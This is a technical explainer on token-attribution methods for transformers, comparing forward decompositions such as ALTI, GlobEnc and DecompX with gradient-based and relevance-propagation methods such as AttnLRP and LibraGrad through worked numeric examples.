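A head's output is the sum of each token's value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so each token has its own term. The residual connection adds the position's old vector, which counts towards that position's part.

LayerNorm is harder to split because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole vector, which depends on every part. The solution is to compute the standard deviation once, from the actual vector, and then treat it as a constant. The other steps are linear, so we can apply them to each part separately:

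LayerNorm(p₁ + … + pₙ) = g(p₁) + … + g(pₙ) + β
g(p) = γ × (p − mean of p) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the whole vector, γ the learned scale and β the learned shift. The attention weights also stay constant, an assumption known as frozen attention, which some backward methods share. At the actual input, none of this is an approximation, and the parts plus the learned constants equal the output vector.

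In the two-token head, the parts are 3 and 0.5, which are already scores because the values are plain numbers. In a real model, each part is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries.

### Lengths, distances and dot products

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) scored each part by its length (norm). This norm-based analysis of single heads in BERT found that the separator token often gets a large attention weight but contributes a short vector. The separator's attention weight and the length of its unweighted vector had a rank correlation of −0.69. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights showed no such pattern.

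*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* extended the analysis to the residual connection and LayerNorm, but ignored β and left out the feed-forward block. It compared the length of the part from other tokens with the length of the part from the position's own vector. In BERT-base, the first length was on average 19% of their sum. Rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection count equally gives 49%, so by this measure rollout greatly overstates how much a layer mixes tokens.

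But the lengths of the parts sum to the output's length only if all the parts point in the same direction. Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−2, 0), so the output is (1, 0). The parts' lengths, 3 and 2, sum to 5, while the output's length is 1. Dividing each length by 5 gives the tokens shares of 60% and 40%. The shares would be the same for (3, 0) and (2, 0), where the second token supports the output instead of opposing it.

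Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed ALTI, which takes direction into account. It scores each part p by its closeness to the output y:

closeness = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − p‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ferrando and colleagues chose it because a few unusually large dimensions can dominate the ordinary length. Dividing each closeness by the total closeness turns it into a share. In the two-token head, the parts are at distances of 0.5 and 3 from the output of 3.5, so their closeness values are 3 and 0.5, the same as in the simple split.

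The rule fails when parts cancel. For parts (3, 0) and (−2, 0), the distances to the output are 2 and 3, both more than the output's own size of 1, so both tokens get a closeness of 0 and their shares are 0/0, which is undefined. This is probably rare in a real layer, which has many tokens, but milder cancellation also distorts the scores. With parts (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), the shares are 100% and 0%, so the second token, which opposes the output, gets the same score as a token that contributes nothing.

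A dot product with the output direction solves this problem:

share of p = (y · p) / (y · y)

The shares for (3, 0) and (−2, 0) are then 3 and −2, which sum to 1. Shares always sum to 1 if the parts sum to y, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. *Contribution Weights* uses this formula. Its regressions on Llama 3.1 8B show how much direction matters. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in these shares. Multiplying the weights by each vector's relative length raised this to 58%, and multiplying them by each vector's alignment with the output raised it to 83%.

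These are shares of a layer's output vector, and they can differ from shares of a logit. If a word's unembedding vector is (0, 1), neither part in the example affects the word's logit. The removal tests in *Contribution Weights* also rank tokens by the absolute value of their shares, which turns 3 and −2 back into 3 and 2.

### From one layer to many

GlobEnc and ALTI trace the parts back to the input tokens by computing a matrix of scores for each layer and multiplying the matrices together, as rollout does with attention weights.

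*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extended norm-based analysis to the second residual connection and the second LayerNorm in each BERT layer. It left out the feed-forward block's output because the block's activation function is nonlinear, so its parts do not sum to the layer's output, even before it takes their lengths. The omitted output still affects the standard deviation in the second LayerNorm. ALTI also leaves out the feed-forward block because it stops at the attention block.

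GlobEnc's results show that including more of the model does not always improve the scores. On film reviews, GlobEnc's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with a gradient-based score. Leaving out both LayerNorms lowered the correlation to 0.73, but including only the first lowered it to −0.21.

Multiplying the layers' score tables loses information even if each layer's scores are right. Suppose the vector at some position is (3, 3), with (3, 0) from the first token and (0, 3) from the second. Length, ALTI's distance rule and the dot product all give each token a 50% share. If the next layer reads only the first dimension, it receives 3, all from the first token. Rollout would still assign 1.5 to each token, because the table records how much each token contributed but not in which dimensions. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), which uses token scores to shorten prompts, also notes that GlobEnc risks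 losing information.

### ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit is an attempt to bring the explained output back in. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, designed it for text generators such as GPT-2, whose residual stream is a plain sum of everything the blocks added. Taking the dot product with a word's unembedding vector u splits the logit in the same way:

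logit = attention terms + feed-forward terms + x⁰ · u + output biases

where x⁰ is the last token's embedding. The formula omits the final normalisation that GPT-2 applies before unembedding, but one can freeze its scale in the same way as the others.

Each attention term is the number of logits that one position in the layer below adds. ALTI's shares then divide that number among the input tokens. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 logits to the prediction "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its score is

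10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6

The shares at each position sum to 1, so this step preserves the total of 14. Adding up all the layers gives

sum of token scores + feed-forward terms + x⁰ · u + output biases = logit

ALTI-Logit therefore conserves the attention terms but does not satisfy completeness, because it leaves the other terms undistributed. The term x⁰ · u could easily be assigned to the last token, but the feed-forward terms are harder to distribute because they also depend on the text. Ferrando and colleagues found a feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 that raises the logits of singular nouns after "this" or "that". After "William described this", it raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies". The neuron's effect here depends on the word "this", but ALTI-Logit assigns none of that effect to it.

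The token scores also have rollout's problem with dimensions. In the (3, 3) example, ALTI-Logit would split the 3 equally between the two tokens, although all of it came from the first.

### DecompX and the feed-forward block

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids rollout by keeping the parts as vectors throughout the network. Every position has one part for each input token, and each layer processes all of them with the same frozen attention weights. In the (3, 3) example, the second token's part, (0, 3), correctly becomes zero when the next layer uses only the first dimension.

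DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line through the origin. If a neuron has input z and output f(z), DecompX multiplies each part of the input by the same ratio, f(z)/z, so the results sum to f(z). This requires a function that is zero at zero, such as ReLU or GELU.

Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a ReLU neuron. The input and output are both 1, so multiplying each part by the ratio of output to input leaves the parts at 3 and −2. If the tokens contribute 3 and −4 instead, the input is −1 and the output is 0, so both parts become 0. These sum to the output, but they don't show that the second token switched the neuron off. Without it, the output would be 3. The Shapley value, with absent parts set to zero, gives 1.5 and −1.5, which also sum to 0 but show that the tokens have opposite effects.

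The learned biases also have to be assigned to tokens, since no token supplies them. DecompX gives each part p a share of the bias b proportional to |b · p|. If b is (1, 0) and the parts are (3, 0) and (−2, 0), the parts get 60% and 40% of the bias. They become (3.6, 0) and (−1.6, 0), which sum to (2, 0), the output with the bias added. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that other rules are possible.

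With this rule, DecompX can continue splitting vectors through the classifier's final layers, and the token scores sum exactly to the class logit. The parts also sum to the full vector at every position in every layer, though DecompX assigns scores only at the end.

However, sharing out the biases can make a token's score differ from the effect of removing its part. In the example, setting the first token's part to zero while everything else stays fixed lowers the first entry by 3, not 3.6. The version without biases predicts this drop correctly but fails completeness. It also ranks tokens about as well. On film reviews, masking the highest-scored tokens lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.635 on average without the biases and by 0.627 with them. Modarressi and colleagues keep the biases mainly because they make it clearer which scores should be positive and which negative.

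| Method | Biases | Feed-forward blocks | From vectors to scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based analysis | Value bias counted with tokens, LayerNorm shift ignored | Left out | Length | No fixed total |
| GlobEnc | LayerNorm shifts ignored | Only their effect on the LayerNorm scale | Length, then rollout | Unrelated to the logit |
| ALTI | Not assigned to tokens | Left out | Distance to the output, then rollout | 1 |
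| ALTI-Logit | Output biases left over | Separate, undistributed terms | Dot product with u, then ALTI's shares | Attention terms only |
| DecompX | Divided among tokens | Same ratio for every part | Continues to the class logit | Logit |

*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends norm-based analysis to the feed-forward block, so it still has the problem with lengths. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the parts as vectors, as DecompX does, but divides each neuron's output among them using a softmax over their contributions to the neuron's input. The shares sum to 1, so the vectors still add up.

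The softmax creates a different problem by giving a positive share even to a part that is zero. Suppose one token contributes 2 to a neuron's input and 99 others contribute nothing. The first token gets e² / (e² + 99), or about 7% of the output, and the other 99 share the remaining 93%. DecompX would give the first token the whole output. The softmax also can't produce a negative share. For contributions of 3 and −2, the shares are 99.3% and 0.7%, even though the second token reduced the neuron's output.

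DePass can still be useful. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful internal states and used DePass to find the input tokens that contributed most to those states. When they gave Llama-2-7b false information along with a question, its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 58% to 10%. Masking the tokens that DePass identified raised accuracy to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method.

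### Null player, symmetry and linearity

If a token's part is zero, lengths, distances and dot products give it a score of zero, and so does DecompX in most cases. This property is weaker than the null player axiom. GlobEnc and ALTI break that axiom in the (3, 3) example, where the second token no longer has any effect but still gets half the credit.

Biases can also break it within a single head. Suppose the value matrix is zero and the value bias is 4, so every token has the value 4. The head then outputs 4 for any text, which makes every token a null player. Norm-based analysis counts the bias as part of each token's vector, and attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 therefore produce scores of 3 and 1. DecompX first separates the bias from the tokens, which is possible because the attention weights sum to 1. The tokens' parts are then all zero, so its rule for dividing the bias among them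 gives 0/0. No other rule could succeed, because Taimeskhanov and Garreau found that the null player axiom conflicts with completeness without a baseline.

With masking, the parts of 3 and 1 violate symmetry, as the attention weights did. If we instead freeze the attention weights and set values to zero, the tokens are no longer interchangeable, so symmetry does not require equal scores.

Norm-based analysis, GlobEnc and ALTI violate linearity because their scores are the same for every logit. ALTI-Logit and DecompX are linear in the logits of a given model because they compute the same vectors and shares for every logit.

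### What frozen attention hides

A token can also affect the output by changing where the model attends. For example, a head might complete the prompt "Ann has a cat and Bob has a dog. Bob's pet is a" by copying the right animal. The word "dog" supplies the copied vector, while the second "Bob" makes the head attend to "dog" rather than "cat". If we freeze the attention weights, "dog" gets credit for the vector, but the second "Bob" gets none for selecting it.

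A third token added to the two-token head shows the same thing in numbers. Suppose this token supplies the query but receives almost no attention itself. The weights on the other two tokens are still 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3.5. Replacing the third token with a different word reverses the weights, and the output becomes

0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5

The third token therefore makes a difference of 1, but its part is about zero. If the part were exactly zero, this would violate sensitivity with the replacement word as the baseline. The parts still sum to 3.5, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

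Hong and colleagues describe freezing as a way to eliminate second-order effects and treat this as a reason to consider DePass faithful. That description is misleading for a token like this one, whose whole effect comes from changing the attention weights.

Tokens also affect attention through their own keys. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives the effect of a small change in one token on an attention output, with separate terms for its query and its key. In the original two-token head, raising the second token's value by a small amount raises the output by 0.25 times that amount. Raising its attention score before the softmax changes the output at a rate of

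0.25 × (2 − 3.5) = −0.375

The frozen parts include only a token's effect through its value, so the second token has a part of 0.5 but a leave-one-out score of −0.5.

The parts alone don't show which tokens direct attention. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the features that matter most for a head's output need not be the ones that determine its attention scores. Finding the latter requires a separate analysis of queries and keys, such as the one in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), which examines why a model attended to a particular token.

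Freezing the normalisation scale hides a similar effect. Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), and RMSNorm divides the sum by the root mean square of its entries. The first entry becomes 3/3.54, or 0.85. Without the second token it would be 3/2.12, or 1.41. The second token lowers the first entry by 0.56, but the decomposition with the frozen scale gives it zero contribution to that entry.

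## Why do gradient scores in a transformer fail to add up, and how is this repaired?

Gradient × Input needs the least computation of the scores that depend on which output is being explained. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the output with respect to the embeddings. The scores add up exactly to the output for a linear function without a constant term, but in a transformer their sum can be far larger than the output or close to zero. Most repairs keep the backward pass but change the gradients of a few operations.

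### Euler's theorem

A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by t multiplies its output by tᵏ. Differentiating f(tx) = tᵏf(x) with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives Euler's theorem:

x₁ ∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₙ ∂f/∂xₙ = k f(x)

The left side is the sum of the Gradient × Input scores, so when the output is nonzero, the scores add up to it only if k = 1. ReLU and linear layers without biases have degree 1, and so does any network built only from them.

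The product of two linear branches has degree 2, so its scores sum to twice the output. For example, f = x₁x₂ equals 6 at (3, 2). The gradient there is (2, 3), so each input scores 6 and the total is 12.

A normalised vector has degree 0, because doubling every entry of the input also doubles the divisor. Its Gradient × Input scores therefore sum to zero. In the RMSNorm example from the previous section, two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the first entry of the normalised vector is 0.85. For that entry, the first token scores 0.54 and the second scores −0.54.

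A transformer has both kinds of operation. An attention head multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, the feed-forward blocks in Llama multiply two branches together, and every block has a normalisation step. But softmax is not homogeneous of any degree, so Euler's theorem alone cannot give the total for a whole attention head.

### The covariance term in attention

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) worked out the total relevance for attention heads and for LayerNorm. They treat Gradient × Input as a form of relevance propagation, in which the relevance of any number inside the network is that number times its gradient. One can then compare the total relevance just above and just below each component. If no component changes the total, the whole network conserves it.

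For an attention head, they found

sum of input scores = sum of output scores + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

where yⱼ is the head's output at position j, q stands for the attention scores before the softmax, and x for the vectors that the head averages. The covariance uses the attention weights at position j as probabilities. It is positive when the head attends most to the tokens that raise the explained output.

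For example, suppose the first token in the two-token head has a key of ln 3 and a value of 4, and the second has a key of 0 and a value of 2. A third token supplies a query of 1 and receives no attention. The attention scores are then ln 3 and 0, so the weights are the usual 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3.5.

| | Through the value | Through the key or query | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
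| First token | 3 | 0.41 | 3.41 |
| Second token | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Query token | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| **Total** | **3.5** | **0.82** | **4.32** |

The covariance between attention scores and values is 0.41. The total of the Gradient × Input scores includes it twice, because each attention score is a product of a query and a key, and the method credits both in full. If the two tokens swapped values, the output would be 2.5 and the covariance −0.41, so the total would be 2.5 − 2 × 0.41 = 1.68.

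The error also varies from head to head. It is zero when the attention scores are all equal and nearly zero when one token gets almost all the attention. If the two attention scores differed by 10 instead of ln 3, the covariance would be less than 0.001. Ali and colleagues conclude that some heads may count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

The equation holds even when the inputs don't average to zero under the attention weights, although the paper states it only for inputs that do. That restriction would be strange, because the average is the head's output, so the output would also be zero. The restriction is unnecessary because the appendix gives a more general equation with two correction terms, each equal to the covariance whether or not the inputs are centred.

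### What LayerNorm does to the total

For LayerNorm without its learned scale and shift, Ali and colleagues derive

sum of input scores = ε / (ε + variance) × sum of output scores

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, the factor is about one millionth, so a total of 3.5 above the LayerNorm becomes 0.0000035 below it. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, put the loss at 99% for these values, but it is really 99.9999%.

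A total near zero means that positive and negative scores cancel regardless of the size of the output. The individual scores need not be small, as the 0.54 and −0.54 in the RMSNorm example show.

How much of the network this affects depends on where the model applies normalisation. BERT normalises the residual stream after each block, so nothing bypasses the LayerNorm. GPT-2 and Llama normalise only the copy of the vector that enters a block, and the residual connection carries the original around the block. But they also normalise the whole vector just before the unembedding, so the scores of the last residual vector sum to almost zero regardless of the logit's size.

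### A check on trained models

Ali and colleagues compared the output with the sum of the scores in two trained models, one that classifies film reviews and one that recognises handwritten digits from image patches. Gradient × Input scores did not add up to the output in either model, and for the digits their sum was almost anticorrelated with it. The sums from the repaired method were much closer to the output, though not exactly equal to it. On the film reviews, rollout and attention flow also failed the check, as expected, since their scores ignore the output being explained.

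They suggest that biases in the linear layers caused the remaining error. The activation function is probably another cause. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the early implementation had no special rule for the activation function and used its ordinary gradient. That works for ReLU, where the gradient times the input equals the output, but not for GELU, the smooth alternative in BERT. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84, but its gradient times the input is 1.08. At −1, the output is −0.16, but the gradient times the input is 0.08, which has the wrong sign.

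### Freezing attention and the normaliser

Relevance propagation began with image classifiers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers and required total relevance to stay constant across layers, but stopped at the attention heads, before reaching the tokens.

Ali and colleagues continue propagating scores back to the tokens, but freeze the attention weights and the standard deviation in each LayerNorm, as forward decompositions such as DecompX do. In the two-token head, the scores are then 3 and 0.5, and the query token gets zero.

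Both rules can be implemented with a command in deep learning software, called detach in PyTorch, that keeps a number's value but blocks its gradient. A user detaches the attention weights and the standard deviations, then runs ordinary Gradient × Input, so neither rule needs a new backward algorithm. This also saves time because the gradient passes through fewer operations. On film reviews, an explanation took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for the unmodified method.

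The repair makes the scores add up to the output, but it can make an individual score less accurate. In the RMSNorm example, freezing the divisor changes the tokens' scores from 0.54 and −0.54 to 0.85 and 0, which add up to the output. But the second token's leave-one-out score is −0.56, so its original score of −0.54 was nearly right, and its repaired score of 0 misses the effect.

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, call the negative gradient signals that pass through the divisor "counterproductive". These signals do hinder getting the right total, but in this example the negative score describes a real effect.

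### Pruning and halving in LibraGrad

LibraGrad extends the repair to the other parts of a transformer and proves that it works. Its starting point is FullGrad, an earlier method that computes Gradient × Input for every bias in the network as well as for the input. Mehri and colleagues call a function FullGrad-complete if these scores add up to its output:

f(x) = Σ (input × its gradient) + Σ (bias × its gradient)

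Any function that is linear plus a constant near the input meets this condition. So do sums and compositions of functions that meet it, including ReLU networks with residual connections. Products and quotients do not meet it. If two functions are FullGrad-complete, the scores for their product sum to twice the output, and those for their quotient sum to zero. Euler's theorem gives the same totals for the versions without biases.

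The method can correct the scores for a product f₁f₂ in two ways. It can scale down the gradients, multiplying the one through f₁ by a and the one through f₂ by b, with a + b = 1, or it can prune one branch by setting its gradient to zero. For x₁x₂ at (3, 2), equal scaling gives each input a score of 3, while pruning gives one input 6 and the other 0. The scores sum to 6 in each case, so we can't use completeness to choose between them.

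Scaling works only if both branches are already FullGrad-complete. After pruning, only the remaining branch has to be. This is why Mehri and colleagues prune wherever one branch contains a difficult nonlinear function:

- In attention, they block the gradient through the softmax and keep the values.
- In normalisation, they block the gradient through the divisor.
- In GELU and similar activations, which multiply the input by a gate between 0 and 1, they block the gradient through the gate.
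- In SwiGLU, the feed-forward block that multiplies two branches, they keep both and halve their gradients.

The attention and normalisation rules match those of Ali and colleagues. The gate rule multiplies every part of a neuron's input by the ratio of the neuron's output to its input, as DecompX does in the forward direction. A transformer with all four changes is FullGrad-complete, and the backward pass takes no more computation than before.

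### Where the biases' share goes

FullGrad-completeness is weaker than completeness because the scores that must sum to the output include scores for the biases. Suppose two tokens contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron with a bias of 5, so its output is 8. The tokens score 2 and 1, and the bias scores 5. With a zero baseline, the token scores also satisfy completeness in this case, since the output at the baseline is 5 and the tokens account for the change of 3.

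FullGrad's requirement and completeness no longer match once the function is nonlinear. ReLU(x − 1) equals 2 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 0. At x = 3, the input scores 3 and the bias scores −1. These sum to the output of 2, as FullGrad requires, but completeness requires the input alone to score 2, because the output rises by 2 between x = 0 and x = 3.

FullGrad-completeness does not guarantee sensitivity either. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that plain gradients violate sensitivity using the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat at x = 2. There the input scores 0 and the outer bias scores 1, which add up to the output of 1. But sensitivity requires the input to have a nonzero score, because moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

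Relevance propagation has the same choice to make. Its standard rule for linear layers, the ε-rule, divides relevance in proportion to each term in the sum, including the bias. The small constant ε in its denominator prevents division by zero and absorbs a little relevance of its own. Achtibat and colleagues count the bias's share as preserved rather than lost, on the grounds that one can view a bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. They also mention two ways to return that share to the inputs:

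| Treatment of the bias | First token | Second token | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its share | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Its share is divided equally | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| It is left out of the proportions | 5.33 | 2.67 | 0 |

The last option becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the tokens contribute 3 and −2.9 and the output with the bias is 5.1, the scores become 153 and −147.9. Giving the tokens the bias's share can also violate the null player axiom, because the tokens then share credit for a constant.

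Arras and colleagues suggest testing software that implements the frozen rules by setting all biases to zero, because the token scores should then sum exactly to the logit. Llama 3 has no biases in its linear or normalisation layers, so its scores sum to the logit without this change when attention and normalisation are frozen and the two feed-forward rules are applied.

### AttnLRP's rules for products and softmax

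Achtibat and colleagues wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys as well, so AttnLRP divides each product equally between its factors instead of freezing the attention weights. They show that this equal split is the Shapley value of a product when absent factors are set to zero. In the two-token head, the term of 3 gives 1.5 each to its value and its attention weight, and the term of 0.5 gives 0.25 to each.

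The relevance at the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with its best linear approximation at the actual input, which gives

relevance of attention score i = qᵢ × (Rᵢ − aᵢ × ΣR)

where qᵢ is the attention score, aᵢ the weight, Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, and ΣR the total over all the weights. For the first token, this is ln 3 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.75), or 0.21. The second token's attention score is zero, so it gets nothing. The 0.21 is then split equally between the first token's key and the query.

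AttnLRP's final scores are 1.60 for the first token, 0.25 for the second and 0.10 for the query token. The query token scores zero when attention is frozen, so its 0.10 here is credit for directing attention. But the three scores sum to 1.96, not 3.5.

AttnLRP uses the frozen divisor for normalisation. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule by linearising at the zero vector instead of the actual input.

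| Component | Plain gradient | Ali and colleagues | LibraGrad | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights × values | Adds covariance terms | Weights frozen | Weights frozen | Half to each, softmax linearised |
| Normalisation | Total near zero | Divisor frozen | Divisor frozen | Divisor frozen |
| GELU and similar | Total differs from output | Plain gradient | Gate frozen | All relevance passes to the input |
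| Product of two feed-forward branches | Twice the output | Plain gradient | Half to each | Half to each |

The results of all these rules depend on which multiplications one treats as a single product, which matters for implementation invariance.

Arras and colleagues prove that AttnLRP, too, is Gradient × Input with some gradients changed. Its softmax rule is the ordinary gradient times the input, and the equal division comes from detaching half of each product. This gradient version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a modified gradient of this kind to find which inputs drive a forecast. It then averages the absolute values of the scores, so the averages would not add up to the forecast even if every rule conserved relevance.

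### Does the softmax rule conserve relevance?

Researchers disagree about whether AttnLRP's softmax rule conserves relevance. Achtibat and colleagues point out that when all N inputs to a softmax are zero, it outputs 1/N for each. They treat this as a hidden bias, which may absorb relevance as any other bias does. Arras and colleagues write that the rule does not conserve relevance, although their overview still lists AttnLRP among the methods that decompose the logit. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) say that their method, DynamicLRP, conserves relevance at every operation. Yet they present the same softmax rule and enable AttnLRP's rules for one of their models, Flan-T5.

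Arras and colleagues are right that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance, as setting both attention scores to zero shows. Each token in the head then has a weight of 0.5, so the output is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. Half of this, 1.5, goes to the attention weights as relevance. The softmax rule multiplies by the attention scores, which are both zero, so the softmax receives 1.5 and passes on 0.

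The softmax also fails to preserve the total when attention scores are unequal. With the usual weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it receives 1.75 and passes on 0.21. If the tokens swap values, it receives 1.25 and passes on −0.21. The total it passes on is half the covariance from the attention equation, which has no fixed relation to the total it receives. This happens because the softmax branch is not complete on its own, and the scaling theorem in LibraGrad shows that dividing a product in half restores the total only if both branches are.

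The hidden bias's share of the relevance is defined as whatever the inputs do not get. If that share counts toward the total, every rule conserves relevance, even one that gives the inputs nothing. The hidden bias also differs from the 1/N that justifies it, because it includes the approximation error. For the first token's weight of 0.75, the linear approximation has a constant of 0.54 rather than 0.5.

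Accepting the loss helps avoid numerical instability. In the case with equal attention scores, strict conservation could divide the 1.5 equally, giving each attention score 0.75. That relevance would then have to be passed back to the query and key. An attention score is the sum of the products of their entries in each dimension. If two such products were 1 and −0.99, the attention score would be 0.01, and dividing 0.75 in proportion would give them 75 and −74.25. If the attention score were exactly zero, the division would be impossible. AttnLRP's rule avoids this because the relevance it assigns shrinks along with the attention score. Achtibat and colleagues report that earlier rules that enforced conservation were often numerically unstable.

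Ali and colleagues avoid both problems by sending no relevance through the softmax at all, at the cost of giving the query no credit.

### Different scores with the same total

Rules that conserve relevance exactly can still distribute it differently. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron, whose output is 1. The ε-rule gives them scores of 3 and −2. The γ-rule, which Achtibat and colleagues use to reduce noise in image models, increases positive weights before dividing up the relevance. If it doubles those weights, the contributions become 6 and −2, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5.

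DynamicLRP splits a sum in proportion to the absolute size of each term, which gives the two tokens scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The total is correct, but the second token seems to support an output that it lowered. Norm-based analysis has the same problem.

Lee and Millan Arias mainly contribute software, DynamicLRP, which defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of requiring new code for each model. The relevance rule for addition needs the numbers that were added, but software that computes gradients doesn't store them, because the gradient of an addition is always 1. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, continues backward until it finds stored values, and recomputes the missing numbers from those. It had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, but as the softmax shows, a rule may not conserve relevance.

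Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf proposed two methods in 2021 that combine attention with gradients. One weights the attention by gradients and relevance scores, then combines the layers as rollout does. According to Achtibat and colleagues, its result approximates the mean of squared relevance. Squares do not add up to the output, since scores of 3 and 0.5, for example, would become 9 and 0.25. Arras and colleagues add that this method's relevance rules do not conserve the total inside attention, and that a later normalisation step forces the total to the right value. Rescaling can give any set of scores with a nonzero total the required total, so a conservation check after this step is a poor test of the rules.

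The second hybrid drops the relevance scores and weights attention by gradients alone, keeping only the positive results. It therefore cannot represent evidence against a prediction. When Ali and colleagues tested it on film reviews, its scores did not add up to the output.

### Positional encodings

A transformer also needs information about the order of its tokens. Some models add a vector for each position to the token's embedding. Llama and many other recent models instead rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier relevance methods left out this positional information and so broke conservation.

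When a position is added to a token's embedding, reporting only the token's share leaves out the position's contribution. If the token contributes 3 and the position contributes 1, the token's share is 1 short of the total of 4. In three sizes of the image model DeiT, positions received 17%, 22% and 9% of the relevance.

Whether this is a violation depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues computed scores for the embeddings with the positions already added, so their totals include the positions' share. If the baseline replaces the words but keeps the positions, the token scores should sum only to the change in output, so there is no reason to credit the tokens with the positions' fixed contribution.

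The case for a separate rule for rotations is weaker. Earlier methods treat a rotation as a fixed linear layer without a bias, which passes on all the relevance it receives. Bakish and colleagues instead split the relevance equally between the rotation and the vector it rotates, so even a rotation by zero degrees, which changes nothing, would get half. They prove that their rules conserve relevance, but the proof assumes that the AttnLRP rules they build on also conserve it, and AttnLRP's softmax rule does not.

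Their other argument uses a small head whose queries and keys are all zero, whose values all equal a bias b, and whose attention depends only on the distance between tokens. Existing rules give both tokens a score of zero, which Bakish and colleagues call unfaithful because the output depends on position. But the words have no effect on the output, so they should score zero under the null player axiom. The calculation also leaves out the softmax. With it, the attention weights sum to 1 and the output is b wherever the tokens are, so the positions are null players too.

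The last step of the method breaks conservation regardless of the earlier rules. To get one score per token, Bakish and colleagues replace every negative relevance value with zero, then add up the values across the token's embedding and position dimensions. Suppose the first token's dimensions have relevance of 4 and −1, and the second token's have 2 and −1.5. The full sums are 3 and 0.5, which total 3.5. With the negative values set to zero, the sums are 4 and 2, which total 6. The totals agree only if no dimension has negative relevance, so the conservation proof does not apply to the method's final scores.

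## Should two networks that compute the same function get the same scores?

Implementation invariance requires equal scores for any two networks that give equal outputs on every input. Relevance propagation can violate it even when the networks differ only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP, for example, splits a product's relevance equally between two factors, so the scores for a longer product depend on how the network pairs its factors.

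### Three factors in two orders

You et al. prove this with f = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, its last step is 6 × 4. Half of the 24 goes to x₃, and the other half is split equally between x₁ and x₂, which get 6 each. If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Total |
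|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, replacing with zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient × Input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both versions of the equal split conserve relevance, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

The function has degree 3, so by Euler's theorem the Gradient × Input scores in the table add up to three times the output. Integrated gradients divides each score by 3, because the gradient grows with the square of the distance α along the path, and α² averages ⅓. The equal split also makes the scores add up to the output, but it does this by halving them at each multiplication. A factor that passes through one multiplication has its Gradient × Input score of 24 divided by 2, and a factor that passes through two has it divided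 by 4.

Ordinary gradients don't have this problem because of the chain rule, which gives the same derivative whichever intermediate steps a network uses. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LRP and DeepLIFT replace gradients with ratios of larger changes, for which the chain rule fails in general. Their example is a pair of ReLU networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

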